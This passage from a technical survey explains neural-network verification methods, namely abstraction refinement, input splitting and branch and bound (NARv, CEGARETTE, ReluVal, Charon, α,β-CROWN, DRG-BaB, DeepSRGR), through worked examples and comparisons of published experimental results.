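In the example with three neurons, the outcome depends on how far the limit lies above the true maximum of 28:

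| Limit to prove | Neurons in the final network |
|---|---|
| 48 or more | 1 |
| At least 36 but below 48 | 2 |
| At least 28 but below 36 | 3 (the original network) |

In the last case, merging saves nothing, and the verifier has checked two simplified networks unnecessarily. This is partly due to the rule for choosing a split. Separating n2 instead of n1 would leave n1 and n3 merged with incoming weights 2 and −2. The largest output would then be 32, so two neurons would be enough to prove a limit of 34. But the rule gives n2 a score of 0 because the merged neuron has exactly the same weights. The rule measures how badly the merged neuron represents n2 and ignores how much better it would represent n1 and n3 without n2.

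Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) found that the problem was severe in practice. In *Abstraction and Refinement*, published in a journal in 2024, they compared their tool, NARv, with the method of Elboher and colleagues on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each of four radii, with a one-hour limit per query. The radius is the largest change allowed in any input. The table gives the results for the version that merges as much as possible at the start. The sizes are averages over solved queries, and the original networks have 300 hidden neurons.

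| Radius | Elboher and colleagues: solved | Hidden neurons at the end | NARv: solved | Hidden neurons at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 884 | 828 | 888 | 271 |
| 0.02 | 731 | 824 | 881 | 210 |
| 0.03 | 368 | 784 | 893 | 212 |
| 0.04 | 233 | 684 | 886 | 229 |

Even on the queries it solved, the older method ended with more than twice as many hidden neurons as the original network. The networks in the robustness tests by Elboher and colleagues were much smaller, perhaps because the queries were easier. Elboher and colleagues chose inputs for which one instruction scored much better than the rest, and checked only whether the second-best instruction could overtake it.

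Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the initial splitting. They show that distinguishing increasing neurons from decreasing ones is enough, which at most doubles the network's size instead of quadrupling it. NARv can also freeze a neuron, replacing it with a constant. The constant is an upper bound on the neuron's value over the input region if the neuron is increasing, and a lower bound if it is decreasing. Freezing can lose less precision than merging two neurons with very different weights.

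NARv keeps refining until the spurious counterexample is gone, but it cannot undo its simplification steps in an arbitrary order. Suppose two neurons feed into two others, the first with weights 1 and 0 and the second with weights 0 and 1, and all four are increasing. Merging the receiving neurons first takes the maximum of each sending neuron's weights, which gives 1 and 1, and merging the sending neurons then adds these to give 2. Merging the sending neurons first adds the weights into each receiving neuron, which also gives 1 and 1, but merging the receiving neurons then takes the maximum, which is 1. Because the order changes the resulting network, NARv records which steps depend on which, so that every refined network still over-approximates the original.

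On larger image-recognition networks, NARv helped most with hard queries. For handwritten digits at the smallest radius, Marabou alone was faster, averaging 60 seconds compared with 100 for NARv with Marabou. At the largest radius, with a limit of ten hours per query, Marabou alone solved 7 of 25 queries and NARv with Marabou solved 20. On a network for colour photographs, Marabou alone solved 16 of 48 queries and NARv with Marabou solved 34.

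### Tightening the limit

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) keeps the original merging rule but changes the property. In its example, the output is 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) for x between 20 and 21, and the verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 800. The true maximum is 714. Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x), which is at least 1,400, so every input in the region is a spurious counterexample. The only possible refinement restores the original network.

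CEGARETTE calculates a lower bound on the merged network's output and an upper bound on the original's. Merging adds at least the difference, 1,400 − 714 = 686, to the output for every input in the region. The tool can therefore raise the limit by 686, to 1,486. The merged network's output never exceeds 1,470, which proves the property without refinement.

In this example, however, the upper bound of 714 already proves that the original network stays below 800. Whenever a raised limit leads to a proof, comparing the original network's upper bound with the original limit would have been enough. Let L be the lower bound for the merged network, U the upper bound for the original and c the original limit. If the merged network never exceeds the raised limit c + L − U, then L cannot exceed it either, so U ≤ c.

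Cohen and colleagues compared CEGARETTE with the method of Elboher and colleagues on robustness queries for ACAS Xu and three digit-recognition networks. CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries and the older method finished 1,618, although the older method finished more on one of the digit networks. Cohen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tighter limits. But CEGARETTE has to bound the original network to obtain those limits, and the comparison did not include a version of the older method that checked these bounds first.

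### Cutting connections and reusing work

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) simplify image-recognition networks in which each neuron in the early layers sees only a small part of the preceding layer. Their tool, CNN-Abs, cuts the incoming connections of neurons in a deep layer and lets each of these neurons take any value within its calculated bounds. It can then delete earlier neurons that no longer affect the output. This loses the relationships between the disconnected neurons. In one small example, two neurons always cancel out, so the output is 0, but after the tool disconnects one of them, the output can reach 2.

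When CNN-Abs finds a spurious counterexample, it reconnects neurons, choosing them by criteria other than the counterexample itself, such as distance from the centre of the image or average value on test images. The choice of ranking had little effect in the experiments, which also included a random order.

On 900 robustness queries for three digit-recognition networks, CNN-Abs solved 13% more than Marabou alone. On queries that both solved, CNN-Abs took 15.7% less time on average. It helped mainly on true properties, which it could often prove on a small network. When a real counterexample existed, it often restored the whole network before finding one, and took about as long as Marabou. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that slow, gradual refinement is ineffective.

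Each round of refinement also starts a new search. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) avoids some of the repeated work by reusing the verifier's results from the previous network. Suppose the verifier has shown that no violation exists when a merged neuron's input is positive. After that neuron is split in two, the verifier can skip every case in which both parts have positive inputs. Reusing results requires changes inside the verifier, whereas the original method works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

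### Developments since 2025

Recent work on merging has moved away from using counterexamples to choose the refinement. Two works from 2025 build on a method by Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff, which merges neurons with similar bounds over the input region by replacing their combined contribution to the next layer with an interval. For example, suppose three neurons have values in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and connect to a neuron in the next layer with weights 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to that neuron's input, so the method can remove all three and add this interval instead.

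*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) uses merged networks to find a set of input attributes that, when held fixed, guarantees a decision even if the other attributes change within given limits. A set that guarantees the decision for the merged network also guarantees it for the original. The tool gradually enlarges the network, which allows it to remove more attributes from the set, until no more can be removed.

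In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) aim to let an independent program check the result. Marabou can already produce a proof about the merged network, and they add rules for proving that this network covers every output of the original. They describe this as work in progress and have not yet tested it experimentally. In both works, the refinement step enlarges the network without using a counterexample to choose which neurons to restore.

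Other recent methods refine the numerical bounds instead of undoing merges. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) divides the range of values a neuron can take. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) responds to a spurious counterexample by splitting the problem into cases based on how a neuron's values in two runs compare.

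## Splitting the input region to prove robustness: ReluVal and Charon

Unlike methods that merge neurons to simplify the network, ReluVal, the verifier by Wang and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and splits the input region into smaller boxes, where its symbolic intervals are more precise. It first bounds the network's output over a box. If the bounds satisfy the property, the box is proved. Otherwise, ReluVal runs the network on a sample point in the box, by default the midpoint, and a violation there is a counterexample. If the point satisfies the property, ReluVal halves the box and repeats these steps on both halves until it has settled every box or reached a preset limit.

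### Cutting the most influential input

ReluVal always cuts an interval in the middle, so it only has to choose which input to cut. For each input, it multiplies the width of the interval by the largest gradient of the output with respect to that input anywhere in the box. This product is called the input's influence, and ReluVal cuts the input with the largest influence. It bounds the gradients by working backwards through the layers. A ReLU's slope is 1 if the neuron is active throughout the box, 0 if it is inactive throughout, and somewhere in [0, 1] if it is unstable.

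One input region of the hiring network contains the women with at most two and a half years of experience. Each interview point adds 0.4 to the output through h1, and each year of experience adds 0.24. Through the unstable neuron h2, each point adds between 0 and 0.2, and each year subtracts between 0 and 0.4. The gradient therefore lies in [0.4, 0.6] for the interview score and in [−0.16, 0.24] for experience. The influence is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the score and 0.24 × 2.5 = 0.6 for experience, so the rule cuts the score at 3.

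This cut does not remove the spurious counterexample at score 1 and zero years of experience. The rule next cuts the score at 2, which does not remove it either, and only then do the two influences become equal. Two cuts in experience, at 1.25 and 1.875 years, would have proved the property. Influence measures how strongly an input can change the output, but the bounds here are loose because of h2, which responds more to experience.

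ReluVal can prove the property in this example with a second technique. If the gradient for an input has the same sign throughout the box, the output's extremes lie at the ends of that input's interval, so ReluVal replaces the interval with its two endpoints. Here the gradient for the score is always positive, so ReluVal only has to check scores 1 and 5. The bounds prove the property immediately at score 5 and after a single cut at 1.25 years at score 1.

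Neither technique uses a counterexample. The midpoint test can end the search, but a midpoint that passes does not affect the next cut, and neither does the point at which the bounds fail.

### Results on the aircraft networks

ReluVal's main test was ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex, a complete verifier that extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming to handle ReLUs. ReluVal was faster on all 15 properties, by a factor of 200 on average, but the speedup varied widely. One property took Reluplex 43 minutes and ReluVal a tenth of a second. Another took Reluplex 34 hours and ReluVal 33 hours. On a third, Reluplex had not finished after five days, while ReluVal needed four hours. Part of the advantage may come from parallel computing, since ReluVal can analyze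 separate boxes on separate processor cores.

Choosing which input to cut by its influence, rather than in a fixed order, reduced the running time by up to 96%, although it reduced the average depth of the tree of cuts by only 11%. A slightly shallower tree can save a lot of work because each extra level can double the number of boxes. The monotonicity check saved a further 17% of the time on average.

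Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with a standard gradient-based attack on 40 properties known to be false. The attack found violations of 24 properties when started from 50 random inputs and 6 when started from 10. ReluVal found violations of all 40.

ReluVal can also continue after finding a counterexample to separate the safe parts of a region from the unsafe ones. In one test, only the distance varied, from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal divided this range into about 262,000 pieces, proved 62.5% of them safe and found a violation in nearly all the others. All the violations were at distances above 6,402.

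### Charon: searching before proving

A gradient search is good at finding violations but cannot prove that none exist. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, combine such a search with proofs in a verifier called Charon. It checks that every input in a region receives a required class K. The margin F(x) is the network's score for K minus its highest score for any other class. For each region, Charon goes through four steps:

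1. *Search.* Charon looks for the input with the smallest margin by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a point in the direction that lowers the margin and returns it to the region if it leaves. The best point found is x\*.
2. *Refute.* If F(x\*) ≤ δ, for a small positive constant δ, Charon stops and returns x\* as a counterexample.
3. *Prove.* Otherwise a learned policy chooses an abstraction, and Charon uses it to bound the network's outputs. If the bounds prove the property, the region is finished.
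4. *Split.* If they do not, the policy chooses a cut, and Charon starts again on each piece.

Suppose Charon checks whether the hiring network, whose margin is its output, hires everyone in the box of all women. At the midpoint of this box, with score 3 and two and a half years of experience, the output is 1.4, so ReluVal's test finds no counterexample. A gradient search that starts there lowers the score and raises the experience until it reaches score 1 and five years. The output there is −0.2, so this point is a real counterexample.

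The search misses the minimum in the box of women with at most two and a half years of experience. It starts from the midpoint and ends at score 1 and no experience, where the output is 0.4. The true minimum is 0.2, at score 1 and two and a half years, but the output rises before it falls on the way there. The property holds in this box, so there is no counterexample to miss. In another region, a search could miss a real counterexample in the same way, which is why Charon needs the other steps.

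### How the best point enters the cut

Charon's policy uses four features of the region and the search result:

- the distance from the centre of the region to x\*
- the margin F(x\*)
- the size of the network's gradient at x\*
- the average length of the region's sides

It multiplies these features by a matrix of learned weights. Two of the resulting numbers determine the abstraction. One selects either intervals or zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that preserve some of the dependence between neurons. The other limits how many of these shapes Charon may combine, since a union of more shapes is more precise but takes longer to compute.

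Three more numbers determine the cut. Two of them choose between the longest side of the region and the input with the largest influence, as defined in ReluVal. The third, r, sets the position after Charon limits it to the range from 0 to 1. If m is the middle of the chosen interval and x\*ᵢ is the value of that input at x\*, the cut falls at

m + r(x\*ᵢ − m).

With r = 0 the cut is an ordinary bisection, and with r = 1 it passes through x\*. In the box where the search ended at zero years of experience, a cut along the experience dimension falls at 1.25 years for r = 0 and 0.625 years for r = 0.5. For r = 1 it would fall on the edge of the box, so Charon moves it slightly inwards.

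The best point therefore guides the refinement even though it is neither a real nor a spurious counterexample. It is not a real one because it satisfies the property in the real network, and it is not a spurious one because the search that finds it never uses the abstraction. Of the points the search found, it comes closest to violating the property, but it does not show where the bounds are loosest.

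Anderson and colleagues learned the policy's weights from only 12 robustness properties of an ACAS Xu network. They used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier settings to choose the next one to try. They minimized total solving time, with a penalty of 1,400 seconds for every property that Charon failed to solve within 700 seconds. They then applied the resulting policy to image classifiers.

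### What δ-completeness promises

With δ = 0, Charon might never stop, because the gradient search could keep missing a violation however small the regions became. Anderson and colleagues prove that, with a positive δ, Charon always terminates and is δ-complete, meaning that it either proves the property or returns a point whose margin is at most δ. Its proofs are sound for any δ, but its counterexamples may not violate the property. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the region contains all women with at most 3.7 years of experience. The network hires all of them, but its output for a woman with score 1 and 3.7 years is only 0.008, so Charon may return her as a counterexample. A smaller δ makes such errors rarer but may require more cuts.

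The proof assumes that the abstraction's set of possible outputs has a diameter of at most C·D, where C is a constant and D is the diameter of the region. If the abstraction fails to prove the property, this set contains an output with a margin of 0 or less. The real output at x\* belongs to the same set, so its margin is at most √2·C·D. Once the region is small enough that √2·C·D < δ, Charon must either prove the property or return x\*.

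The argument also needs every cut to reduce the diameter by at least some fixed proportion. Anderson and colleagues say this is easy to ensure by keeping cuts away from the edge of the region, but the choice of side matters too. Halving the short side of a 100 by 1 box reduces its diameter by less than 0.004%, so a policy that kept cutting short sides could never terminate.

### Charon's results

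Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 robustness problems for seven image classifiers. In each problem, pixels above a certain brightness could become brighter, while the others stayed fixed. Every tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem. One baseline was AI², an incomplete verifier that uses an abstraction chosen by the user and cannot find counterexamples. Anderson and colleagues reimplemented it because they had no access to the original. ReluVal and Reluplex could not handle the one convolutional network, which left 585 problems for those comparisons.

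| Baseline | Problems | Solved by Charon, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI² with one zonotope | 602 | 84.7% more |
| AI² with up to 64 zonotopes | 602 | 59.7% more |
| ReluVal | 585 | 2.6 times as many |
| Reluplex | 585 | 16.6 times as many |

The gradient search clearly helped. Charon refuted 123 of the 585 properties, Reluplex refuted one and ReluVal none.

The evidence for the learned policy is weaker. On properties that hold, ReluVal solved 35% to 70% of the problems that Charon solved, depending on the network. Anderson and colleagues attribute this difference to learning, but the two tools also use different abstractions, and Charon's software did not support ReluVal's. The experiments did not include a version of Charon that always cuts in the middle, so they do not show how much the position of x\* contributes.

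### A splitting rule learned by reinforcement learning

Charon's policy has only a few weights and reduces each region to four numbers. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) train a neural network to choose each split using much more information. The network works inside the verifier Marabou and splits on neurons instead of inputs. For each split, it chooses an unstable ReLU and which case, active or inactive, to try first.

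The learned rule takes as input each candidate neuron's bounds and its scores under several existing splitting rules. One of these scores measures how badly the solution of the simplified problem violates the neuron's ReLU constraint, so information from a possible spurious counterexample can influence which neuron is split. The rule also takes the depth of the search and the number of neurons still undecided.

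The training penalizes each choice according to the number of further splits it causes. If k neurons are undecided, the search below that point can contain at most 2ᵏ − 1 splits, and the penalty is the actual number divided by this maximum. Swisa and Katz found that this worked better than a fixed penalty for each split. But the penalty almost vanishes near the top of the tree: with 100 neurons undecided, even a million further splits give a penalty of less than 10⁻²⁴. Training from scratch brought no overall gain, so Swisa and Katz first trained the rule to imitate existing ones and then let it learn from its own searches. They kept an existing rule for the first three levels of the tree.

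They trained one version for ACAS Xu safety properties and another for robustness, each on about 5% of the queries. Training took about two hours. The table gives the results on the remaining queries, with each timeout counted as one hour.

| Splitting rule | Safety: solved of 170 | Average time | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
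| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The learned rule reduced the average time by 6% to 56%, but the largest reductions were relative to Pseudo-Impact, by far the weakest alternative. Compared with the fastest existing rule, it reduced the average time by 10% on safety properties and 6% on robustness. All the robustness queries concerned a single network, and Swisa and Katz leave transferring a learned rule to other networks for future work.

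### Passing results from a region to its pieces

ReluVal and Charon discard most of what they calculated about a region when they cut it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reuses the linear lower bound on the output, which may prove the property for part of a box even if it can't prove it for the whole box. In the box of women with at most two and a half years of experience, constant bounds on h2 give the lower bound 0.4s + 0.24e − 0.8. This is positive wherever the score is above 2 or experience is above 1.67 years. A verifier can therefore shrink the box to scores from 1 to 2 and experience from 0 to 1.67, removing 83% of its area without cutting it.

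Recalculating the bound over the smaller box and clipping again leaves scores up to 1.17 and experience up to 0.28 years. In this box, h2 is always inactive and the bounds are exact, which completes the proof. Each step shrinks the box around the spurious counterexample at score 1 and no experience, which stays inside it.

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN, the verifier that later won the 2026 competition. After each cut, both pieces inherit their parent's bound, and the verifier clips each piece separately. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN without clipping examined 7.15 million boxes and settled 138 properties in 281 seconds. With this simple form of clipping, it examined 2.56 million boxes and settled 139 properties in 150 seconds. A more thorough form, which also tightens the bounds on individual neurons, needed 1.53 million boxes but took 169 seconds because each box required more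 work.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, pass on a different kind of result: conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive neurons that no violating input in the region can produce. A conflict that holds for a region also holds for each piece of it, because the piece contains only inputs from that region. But a conflict learned on one piece may fail elsewhere in the region.

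Suppose a verifier is looking for rejected women and has shown that h2 cannot be inactive for any of them, because the output would then be 0.4s + 0.24e, which is at least 0.4. It runs out of time and splits the input region at 2.5 years of experience. The conflict still holds in both halves, so the verifier only has to consider the case where h2 is active. The output is then 0.6s − 0.16e, which is at least 0.2 in the lower half, so that half is proved.

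Larger networks can have many conflicts, and each can involve many neurons. Elsaleh and colleagues give these conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over true-or-false variables can be satisfied. At each step, the solver checks whether the current combination of active and inactive neurons contains a known conflict or forces other neurons to be active or inactive.

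They built this into Marabou and tested it on queries from the training of a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. The verifier had five seconds for its first attempt, and after each timeout it halved the widest interval and allowed the pieces 1.5 times as long. On the 491 queries that needed splitting, reusing conflicts cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up. The verifier solved all 491 with reuse and 489 without it. The gain is surprisingly large because the verifier recorded only 7.9 conflicts on average, and they ruled out a case or fixed a neuron only 1.7 times.

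The same reasoning applies when a verifier searches for the largest radius at which a network is robust. Conflicts found at a larger radius remain valid for a smaller one. On handwritten digits, reusing them made this search 1.35 times faster and increased the number of inputs solved from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

### Five inputs and 3,072 inputs

Splitting the input region works well only if the network has few inputs. A network that takes a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, one for each of the three colours in each pixel. The table compares this network with ACAS Xu.

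| | 5 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes after halving every input once | 2⁵ = 32 | 2³⁰⁷² ≈ 6 × 10⁹²⁴ |
| Boxes after 20 levels of cuts | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Inputs that 20 cuts can narrow | all 5, to 1/16 of their width | at most 20, to half their width |
| Total width of all intervals after 20 cuts | 6.25% of the original | at least 99.67% of the original, if each cut is in a different input |

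The last row assumes that all intervals start with the same width. Splitting the region into a million boxes gives a verifier much tighter bounds when the network has five inputs, but barely tightens them when it has 3,072, unless a few inputs account for most of the looseness. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) accordingly calls input splitting intractable for image classification.

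ReluVal's results on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, fit this calculation. It proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel's value could change by at most 1, and 721 when the limit was 2. At higher limits, the proportion fell quickly towards zero. The ReluVal team's paper *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* reported that ReluVal always timed out on these networks at limits of 5 or more. With the more precise sloping-line bounds, it settled 15% more cases on average but still usually timed out at large limits.

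Charon could handle images partly because its test problems allowed only the brighter pixels to change, which left fewer input dimensions to split. Its gradient search can also find a violation without any splits, and a precise abstraction may prove a region robust without them.

Input splitting is still used when a network has few inputs. The rules for choosing where to cut have changed little. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on verifying neural controllers, describes one rule that cuts the widest interval and another that weights each input by its effect on the current bounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT, third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones, while CORA, which came sixth, splits both at once.

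## Splitting on neurons and choosing the next piece: counterexamples in branch and bound

Verifiers for networks with many inputs usually split on neurons instead. They pick an unstable neuron and analyze the cases where it is active and inactive separately. ReLU is linear in each case, so the analysis no longer has to approximate that neuron.

### A neuron as a cut through the input region

Fixing a neuron also cuts the input region along a surface that the network's weights define. For women in the hiring network, the input of h2 is −0.2s + 0.4e, which is positive when e > s/2. Splitting on h2 therefore cuts the box of all women along a slanting line, from half a year of experience at score 1 to two and a half years at score 5. Above the line the output is 0.6s − 0.16e, and below it the output is 0.4s + 0.24e. This split is enough to prove that the network hires every woman with at most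 two and a half years of experience. ReluVal's rule made two cuts on the same region that did not help.

A neuron in the first layer cuts the region along a flat surface. A deeper neuron's input depends on earlier neurons, so its surface bends wherever one of them switches on or off. A single cut on a neuron can depend on all 3,072 inputs of a small photograph, whereas halving an interval narrows only one. But a region with N unstable neurons can require up to 2ᴺ pieces, and image classifiers have thousands of neurons. Branch and bound is practical only because it discards a piece as soon as the bounds prove the property there.

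### How α,β-CROWN bounds a piece

α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with sloping lines like those of symbolic interval analysis. For an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u], the upper line is the same, rising from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, but the lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier works backwards from the margin, using the upper line for neurons that lower the margin and the lower line for those that raise it. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true margin. Every permitted α gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any time without losing soundness.

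After a split on a neuron, the piece is no longer a box, so bounds computed over the whole box can be too loose. Suppose the property is that no woman's output in the hiring network exceeds 2.7. In the piece where h2 is inactive, the output is 0.4s + 0.24e. This formula gives 3.2 at score 5 and five years of experience, but h2 is active for that applicant, so she is outside the piece. A verifier that uses only the box to compute bounds cannot prove the property, even though it has no neuron left to split.

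*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by adding a multiple of the split condition to the bound. In the inactive piece, −0.2s + 0.4e is at most 0, so subtracting β(−0.2s + 0.4e) from the output, for any β ≥ 0, cannot lower it, and the result is a valid upper bound. With β = 0.6 the bound becomes 0.52s, which is at most 2.6. In the active piece the condition has the opposite sign, and adding 0.4(−0.2s + 0.4e) gives 0.52s again, so both pieces satisfy the property. The verifier also finds good values of β by gradient ascent. The proof of completeness relies on the fact that once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the best β gives the exact minimum.

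The method suits graphics processors, which can bound many pieces at once. Wang, Zhang and their colleagues tested it on three convolutional networks (Base, Wide and Deep) that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. On 100 properties of the Base network, it examined 208,018 branches on average in 118 seconds. An older verifier that solved a linear program for each piece examined 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds, though it ran on different hardware. α,β-CROWN won the annual competition in 2021 with this method. The 2026 version, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds, and can split on activation functions other than ReLU.

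When the bound fails to prove the property, α,β-CROWN can run the real network on the input x\* that minimises the bound. If x\* is spurious, the usual splitting rules do not use it. BaBSR estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. FSB (filtered smart branching) takes the best few candidates, calculates bounds for the resulting pieces and picks the candidate with the largest improvement.

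### Splitting the neuron with the largest gap

DRG-BaB, which Li and colleagues built into α,β-CROWN, uses the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split. They present it as a form of CEGAR in which the linear bounds are the abstraction and splitting a neuron is the refinement.

Finding x\* takes almost no extra work. The minimum of a linear function over a box lies at a corner, so each attribute takes the lower end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and the upper end if negative. For the box of all women, the lower bound on the output of the hiring network is about 0.53s − 0.02e − 0.64. Its minimum is at score 1 and five years of experience, and the real network rejects a woman with those values. For women with at most three and a half years of experience, the bound is about 0.51s + 0.02e − 0.55, and x\* is at score 1 and no experience. The bound there is −0.04 but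 the real output is 0.4, so this counterexample is spurious.

Since x\* is a corner of the original box, it may lie outside the piece that the verifier is examining. A real violation there still disproves the property, because the property covers the whole box.

DRG-BaB then scores each unstable neuron that lowers the margin:

score = |A| × (height of the upper line at x\* − ReLU(z\*)),

where A is the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound and z\* is its input at x\*. The second factor is the relaxation gap, the amount by which the approximation overstates the neuron's output at that point. In the last example, h2 has A = −1 and z\* = −0.2. The upper line has height 0.44 there and the true output is 0, so the score is 0.44, exactly the difference between the real output and the bound. Splitting h2 removes this gap and proves the property, with outputs of at least 0.04 in the active piece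 and 0.4 in the inactive one.

Neurons that raise the margin get a score of 0. Their error comes from the lower line, which the verifier can already improve by adjusting α, while l and u completely determine the upper line. In experiments, on the properties that both versions solved, leaving out the lower gaps cut the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on CIFAR-10 Base, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide, and from 976 to 9 on Deep.

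Li and colleagues illustrate the score with two neurons of equal weight:

| | Wide neuron | Narrow neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | [−2, 18] | [−4, 4] |
| Upper line | 0.9z + 1.8 | 0.5z + 2 |
| Input at x\* | 8 | 0 |
| Height of the line at x\* | 9 | 2 |
| True output at x\* | 8 | 0 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A rule that prefers wide ranges would split the first neuron, but the second contributes twice as much error at x\*. (The published example gives both neurons the weight +1. For the upper lines to matter, the weights have to be negative.)

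The example shows that width is a poor guide to which neuron to split. It does not show that the location of x\* is needed, because a rule that compared only the largest gap for each neuron would make the same choice. The gap below an upper line is always largest at z = 0, where it is 1.8 for the wide neuron and 2.0 for the narrow one. The location matters if x\* instead gives the narrow neuron an input of 3, because that neuron's gap is then 0.5 and DRG-BaB splits the wide neuron.

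Removing the largest gap does not always remove the counterexample. If the weights are −1 and the real margin at x\* is 0.5, the two gaps lower the bound there to −2.5. Splitting the narrow neuron raises the bound to −0.5, which is still negative, so the verifier has to split again.

### Mixed results for DRG-BaB

The table gives the mean number of branches for each rule, with the median in brackets, and the mean time per property. The last network classifies handwritten digits.

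| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1), 9.8 s | 8 (0), 7.1 s | 6 (0), 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5), 25.2 s | 52,884 (4), 30.9 s | 19,768 (3), 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52), 40.7 s | 48,757 (50), 29.4 s | 34,936 (32), 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0), 8.5 s | 996 (0), 9.6 s | 651 (0), 8.4 s |

On the Deep network, DRG-BaB reduced the mean number of branches from 1,699 to 8. The medians were 1 and 0, so most of these properties needed almost no splitting with either rule, and a few hard ones must account for nearly all of the difference. DRG-BaB saved less than three seconds per property on average.

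On the Wide network, the mean number of branches rose from 33,533 with BaBSR to 52,884 with DRG-BaB, even though DRG-BaB needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the properties. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to a few outliers. When results are this skewed, one or two properties can determine which rule has the better mean. The proportion of timeouts also rose, from 3% to 4%.

FSB needed the fewest branches on average on all four networks and the least time on three, without using the counterexample. Trying out a few splits takes more work per branch, but it reduced total time on the harder networks.

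### How much the location adds

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the score one at a time. In the most direct test of the counterexample's usefulness, they measured the gaps at the centre of the region instead of at x\* and changed nothing else.

| Version of the score | Deep: mean branches | Time | Wide: mean branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score, gaps at x\* | 8 | 7.1 s | 52,884 | 30.9 s |
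| Gaps at the region's centre | 11 | 7.5 s | 79,847 | 45.1 s |
| Height of the upper line at z = 0 | 11,385 | 14.9 s | 96,097 | 55.2 s |
| Gaps at x\*, gradients of the real network | 310,939 | 212.1 s | 695,209 | 398.0 s |

On the Deep network, moving from the centre to x\* saved three branches and less than half a second. On the Wide network, using the centre instead of x\* took 51% more branches and 46% more time, although the median was 4 both times. The location therefore seems to help on some hard properties and make little difference elsewhere, but two networks are not much evidence. BaBSR, which uses no location, needed fewer branches on the Wide network than any version in the table.

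The choice of sensitivity had a far larger effect. When Li and colleagues replaced the coefficients of the linear bound with the gradients of the real network at x\*, the mean number of branches on the Deep network rose from 8 to more than 300,000. A neuron that is inactive at x\* does not affect the real output there, so its gradient is zero. It can still loosen the bound, because its upper line lies above zero at that point. In the hiring network, h2 is inactive at score 1 and no experience, but it causes the whole error.

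### Refinement guided by a whole spurious region

A spurious counterexample is only one of many points that the approximation wrongly allows. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses all of these points together. Its tool, DeepSRGR, first bounds the network with DeepPoly, an older method that also uses one upper and one lower line for each unstable neuron. If the proof fails, DeepSRGR takes the linear constraints of the approximation and adds the condition that the property is violated. The points that satisfy all of these constraints form a potential spurious region, which must contain any real counterexample.

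DeepSRGR then solves linear programs to find the smallest and largest values of every input and every unstable neuron within this region. It runs DeepPoly again with these narrower ranges. If the new bounds rule out a violation, or the constraints contradict one another, the region contains no real counterexample and the property holds.

In an example by Yang and colleagues, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the network has two outputs:

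y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5)

The property is y₂ > y₁. The second neuron is always active, but the input of the first lies in [−2, 2], so its upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. The difference y₂ − y₁ is then at least 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5, but this bound falls to −0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = −1, so the proof fails.

A violation would require 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≤ 0. Within the box, this is possible only if x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ −2/3, so the search can be limited to a smaller box. There, the input of the first neuron lies in [−1/3, 1], and its upper line becomes 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25. This line gives y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25 throughout the smaller box, which proves the property.

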